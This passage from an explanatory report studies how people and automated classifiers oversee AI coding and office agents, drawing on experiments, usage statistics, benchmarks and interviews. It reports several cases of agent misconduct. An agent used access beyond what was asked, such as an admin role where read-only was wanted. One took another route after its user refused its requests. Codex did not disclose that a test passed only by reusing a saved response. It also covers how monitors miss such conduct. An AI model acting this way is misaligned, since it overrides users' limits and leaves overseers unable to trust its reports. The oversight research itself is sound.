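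Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so a firm couldn't assume that making reviewers wait would help them find errors.

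After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Practice and the suspicion that the tasks contained traps may each explain some of the improvement. Still, the result gives firms a reason to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

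A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is tentative.

Even a careful check of the output can't reveal everything an agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may not appear in the code it produces. For instance, an invoice agent might copy the customer list to an outside service while writing the emails, and the sent folder would look normal.

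### Letting software review the agent

If people miss so much, a firm could have software do some of the reviewing. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, some with manual approval and others with a classifier reviewing the actions. A model labelled 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the classifier sessions. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

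The classifier can catch errors that no plan would show. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch. The safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the share of deliberately designed attacks that the classifier missed in tests from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

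In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the eleven actions that the tasks required. When people were asked to approve flagged actions, they let useful ones through but also approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all ten. A firm might prefer blocking for actions that can wait a day, such as sending a reminder, even if it sometimes stops useful ones.

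A classifier that looks for dangerous commands would probably allow a polite reminder to a customer with a disputed bill, because the manager's plan calls for that email. To block it, the classifier would have to check the ledger and treat the dispute as a reason not to send the reminder.

Another kind of automated reviewer leaves the decision to a person but points out what they should look at. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, created a benchmark for such monitors, called AgentMonBench. The monitors have to find important choices in software projects and locate the evidence for them. The benchmark has three sets of 100 cases:

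- *SpecGAP*: the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify.
- *SilentSwap*: the researchers made five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but still pass its existing tests, and the monitor has to find them.
- *FeedbackTrace*: the monitor reads a real conversation with a coding agent up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the choice that caused the objection.

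FeedbackTrace is closest to the manager's situation. In one case, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Eight models found at least one of the correct pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of the cases when they read the original record. When Sun and colleagues used a program to group the record into actions and link each action to its evidence, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Without the program, the average for three models fell from 67% on the third of cases with the shortest records to 42% on the third with the longest.

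Sun and colleagues connected their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in five research tasks. With the method, Codex disclosed problems that it hadn't mentioned without it. In one task, a test of an online service had passed by reusing a saved response, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. These cases show that a monitor can give the user a useful question to consider, but the benchmark tests models and doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with the models' help. Showing people the problem may not be enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could see it.

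### Which errors each moment can catch

No study covered here compares all the moments of review on the same tasks. The errands experiment compared editing a plan with supervising actions, and Yan compared rules set in advance with approval during the run. The first Magentic-UI study offered people every kind of intervention at once, so it can't separate their effects. The catch rates come from tasks of very different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the moments. It is easier to compare what a person can see at each moment.

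| When the manager steps in | Wrong cut-off date | Missing bank check | Disputed bills counted as "unpaid" | Mistake during the run, such as a duplicate email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the plan | Yes | Only if she thinks of it | Only if the screen shows disputes | No |
| Approving each email | If the prompt shows the due date | Only if she thinks of it | If the prompt shows the dispute or she remembers it | Yes, if she remembers the earlier email |
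| Watching the run | If the agent shows due dates and she can stop it in time | Only if she thinks of it | If she recognises a customer in time | Yes, for emails not yet sent |
| Checking the results | Yes, but after sending | Yes, by comparing the emails with the bank account | Yes, by comparing the emails with the ledger | Yes, unless it leaves no trace in the output |

Plan review helps most with a mistake like the wrong date, because one correction fixes all forty emails. If she approves the emails one by one, she has forty chances to notice the mistake, but she may be paying less attention by the time she reaches a customer for whom the date is obviously wrong.

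Mistakes during the run, such as the wrong bookings for the trip to Japan in the errands experiment, are the clearest reason to keep a later check. A program can check for duplicates and wrong amounts more reliably than a tired person can, if the firm tells it what to compare.

The missing bank check is the hardest error to catch before the emails go out. The manager gets no approval prompt for a step the agent never proposes, and if she watches the run, she sees only what the agent does. She can find the error by comparing the drafts with the bank account, but that means doing the missing step herself.

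## Usage records, interviews and surveys from people who work with agents

Records of everyday use cover months of real work, in which people review an agent while trying to get something else done. These records rarely show whether a reviewer missed an error, whereas researchers running an experiment can tell because they planted the error. Anthropic has published several sets of figures about Claude Code.

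### Approvals, standing permissions and prompts switched off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in manual mode. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people get so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all commands. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, is better evidence that people don't read closely. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands by August, or Anthropic may have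 counted differently.

Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. Claude Code lets them write standing permissions, which are rules that let the agent run a type of command without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had allowed any command and another 43% had allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data. It doesn't specify whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

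The office manager might write a rule such as "The agent may use my email" after approving her fortieth reminder. The rule would save her the clicking, but it would also allow messages she would never have approved.

Experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and people with long experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for new users. Some people seem to have stopped approving each step and started intervening when something looks wrong. We can't tell from these figures whether they intervened at the right moments.

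### What a rejected plan means

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the files and proposes changes before making any. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, because a plan is easier to read than a raw command and doesn't arrive dozens of times a day, but people may also reject plans for other reasons.

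According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve a plan and let the agent proceed under automatic review, approve it and check each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and describe what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more step chooses the same option as someone who has found a serious mistake. Users can also correct the plan in a text editor before approving it, so the records may show only an approval even when the user caught an error.

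Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, because each plan contains many decisions and people tend to want one when the task is unclear. xAI's *Plan Mode*, which describes a similar approval screen in another coding agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and skipping it for obvious fixes.

In the notation of the decision rule, where q is the share of plans that are right, d the share of wrong plans the reviewer stops and f the share of right plans the reviewer rejects, the rejection rate is

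(1 − q)d + qf

Very different reviewers can produce the same rate:

| Plans that are wrong | Wrong plans rejected (d) | Right plans rejected (f) | All plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 100% | 0% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The last reviewer sends plans back for reasons unrelated to errors, such as preferring a different method, and misses most of the plans that are wrong.

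Repeated revisions of the same plan can also raise the rejection rate. If every task ends with an approved plan, a rejection rate of 39% means about 64 rejections for every 100 approvals. All 64 could come from 20 tasks on which people asked for about three revisions each, with the other 80 plans approved the first time. To measure whether people check plans for errors, Anthropic would have to record what they asked to change and whether it was an error.

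Other records support the view that people use planning to steer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Planning or exploring was the main activity in 14% of sessions. Each instruction set off about ten actions, so in a typical session the agent did much that the user hadn't decided.

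The model could verify success, for example from passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or above. The model classified expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who supervised well were more likely to count as experts. This makes it hard to separate the effects of knowledge from those of supervision.

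### Serious harm under manual and automatic review

Claude Code offers auto mode, which relies on the classifier, as an alternative to manual approval. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covered May and June 2026 and included only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions had higher rates of harm at every level of severity tested.

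The comparison was not randomised, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the manual sessions may have involved higher stakes. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more opportunities to do harm in a session.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. That could happen if, for example, sessions were more likely to be flagged when the classifier blocked an action. Anthropic doesn't report the totals. The comparison agrees with the experiment on paid testers, but it doesn't measure how much harm auto mode prevents.

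In the March tests, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

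### Automatic review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for Pro, Max and Team subscribers who had not already chosen a different default. According to a newer version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this now applies to all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on recent releases. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

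Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as what typical users do with prompts and lets the agent work for hours without interruption. At business customers that adopted it, auto mode users submitted about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have switched first. Sparing people routine questions also fits Horvitz's advice to consider the user's attention.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems makes sense for those people, but the advice alone won't make others careful. Many people will answer prompts for these changes after months of letting software handle the routine ones.

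The new default makes plan review more important. The first option on the plan screen approves the plan and starts auto mode, so approving the plan may be the last thing the user has to do before the work is finished. A course from Anthropic describes this way of working, in which an engineer revises and approves the plan, the agent makes the changes without asking about each one, and people review the finished work. It also suggests tracking how often the final code matches the approved plan. An office could do the same by comparing the list of customers in the plan with the recipients in the sent folder.

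### A research assistant whose plans few people edited

Google's Gemini Deep Research shows the user a research plan before it spends several minutes reading websites and writing a report. Users can change the plan by selecting "Edit plan", according to Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*. In Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research*, a podcast from February 2025, the product's leads, Aarush Selvan and Mukund Sridhar, said that nobody had edited the plan in early tests. The team added the button to draw attention to the option, but most people still pressed start without editing the plan.

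The team gave no percentages. They thought the plan was useful even to people who didn't edit it, because it showed them what kind of report they would get. It could also introduce them to aspects of a topic they hadn't known to ask about. But someone who doesn't know what to ask would probably find it hard to notice what the plan has left out.

The screen design may have discouraged editing. In April 2025, a user complained in *First impressions of the new Gemini Deep Research (with 2.5 Pro)* that the plan was hidden behind a button while everything else on the screen prompted people to start. Requesting a change produced an entirely new plan with no changes marked, so the user had to reread it all to check whether it reflected the request.

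These accounts are early and informal, but they give reason not to assume that Claude Code's 39% applies to other products. A developer whose project could break has more reason to send a plan back than someone who risks losing a few minutes to a poor report. Claude Code also offers "keep planning" alongside its approval options. An office manager looking at a filled-in form and a large Run button may behave more like Google's users, although her mistakes could do more harm than theirs.

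### Why developers plan with their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. The researchers were at Microsoft, and 12 of the developers worked for the same company. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers grouped the developers' descriptions of their work into four forms of oversight:

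- *A priori control*: setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete.
- *Co-planning*: working out the goals and steps with the agent.
- *Real-time monitoring*: following the agent's actions and interrupting if necessary.
- *Post hoc review*: checking and correcting the finished work.

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fell into these groups.

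The developers planned with agents mainly so they would have less to review and fix later. One had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Others planned because they already knew which of several workable solutions they wanted, or because they had to follow their company's coding rules. The developers also broke work into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show the agent what they meant.

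These are mostly reasons to steer, but small pieces and agreed tests also give people something to check the result against.

Developers found it hard to know how much detail a plan needed. One explained that an agent told to go from X to Y with a stop at T may build exactly that route, while a good programmer would see the need for a setting that controls how long to stop. People leave out what seems obvious to them. The manager, for example, may never mention disputed bills because she has always known not to pursue payment on them.

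Planning together could also weaken the final review. Several developers checked the plan instead of the code, assuming it faithfully described what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. This is risky because Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from their plans. People who have put effort into a plan may be especially inclined to rely on it this way. Other developers relied on passing tests, skimmed the output or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. One developer, however, read and approved every line.

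Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because there is more information than anyone can read. They chose to study experienced users at well-funded companies. These users mostly gave their agents small tasks and rarely watched them work. People supervising longer runs may need different habits.

### What people say about permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026 and used their answers to design a survey. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight.

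| What respondents said they did | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Checked the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Became less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
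| Reviewed changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Approved requests by default | 20.6% |

People could choose several answers, and many varied their approach. They gave lack of time, fatigue and too much information as reasons for skipping the reasoning. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

Fewer people probably read the requests carefully than said they did. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited through their contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

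Respondents did try to focus on the requests that mattered. About three-quarters looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to catch actions that look dangerous, but it is unlikely to catch a mistaken reminder that looks routine. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would at least distinguish the invoice plan's send step from the steps that only read the ledger.

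They also warn that users may repeatedly approve out of fatigue or hurry rather than preference, which matters for any agent that learns from its users' behaviour, as LookOut did.

Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had meant to set. A refusal can forbid a single action, such as reading a password file, or a whole approach, such as doing anything that needs the password. If the manager deletes a reminder to one customer, the agent might email a different person at the same company. A plan screen could prevent that by asking whether she wants to remove only that message or stop contacting the customer.

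### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem goes beyond tired people clicking "approve" and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote the Microsoft interview study, so the two papers aren't entirely independent.

The argument is that good oversight requires attention, knowledge of the task, and the habit of questioning what one reads, and that people keep these abilities by using them. When an agent does the work and a person only approves it, the person gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which better automation leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails.

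Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, models will learn to write more plans like that, which would make the plans easier to approve but no better.

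They propose six groups of remedies, which they expect to work best in combination. The invoice examples here are illustrations.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction: make people think before they approve | The manager enters the cut-off date herself before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design: save people's attention for matters of judgment | Software checks for duplicates, and she decides about doubtful accounts |
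| Behavioural monitoring: measure how well people are reviewing | The firm occasionally plants a wrong date and checks whether she notices |
| Training and exercises: keep up the skills that oversight needs | She chases one month's invoices without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling: limit fatigue | She and the bookkeeper take turns |
| Role design: give the job to someone with the right knowledge and incentives | The person with a cash target doesn't approve the plan |

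Developers would build much of the friction, decision design and monitoring into their products, while employers would handle the training, schedules and roles. An advantage of taking turns and separating roles is that neither relies on people noticing their own tiredness.

There is limited evidence that supervising agents does lasting harm to people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of other automation and AI tools, including a few early studies of essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience, but they don't measure the same people before and after months of supervising agents. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but that could be due to fatigue, which a break might cure, rather than a loss of skill. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than beginners, which would be surprising if they had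 simply become passive.

The paper answers three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions they have to authorise. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper responds that using explanations takes attention, and that people may trust an agent more because it offers one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment supports this second response. Their improved record of a run didn't help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident in the errors they missed.

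The third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse. Automatic review challenges their position more immediately, because it doesn't require perfect AI. They propose machine checks, but only for properties that need no judgment. Anthropic's classifier goes further by judging whether the user authorised an action, and it caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Preserving people's ability to review routine commands may not be worth the effort if software reviews them better. The paper's case is stronger for decisions that depend on something only a person knows, such as which customers are disputing their bills.

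The remedies also have drawbacks, some of which the authors point out. Recording how long someone spends on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager who knows that her employer times her reviews can leave the plan open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, but if they are always wrong dates, she may learn to check only the dates.
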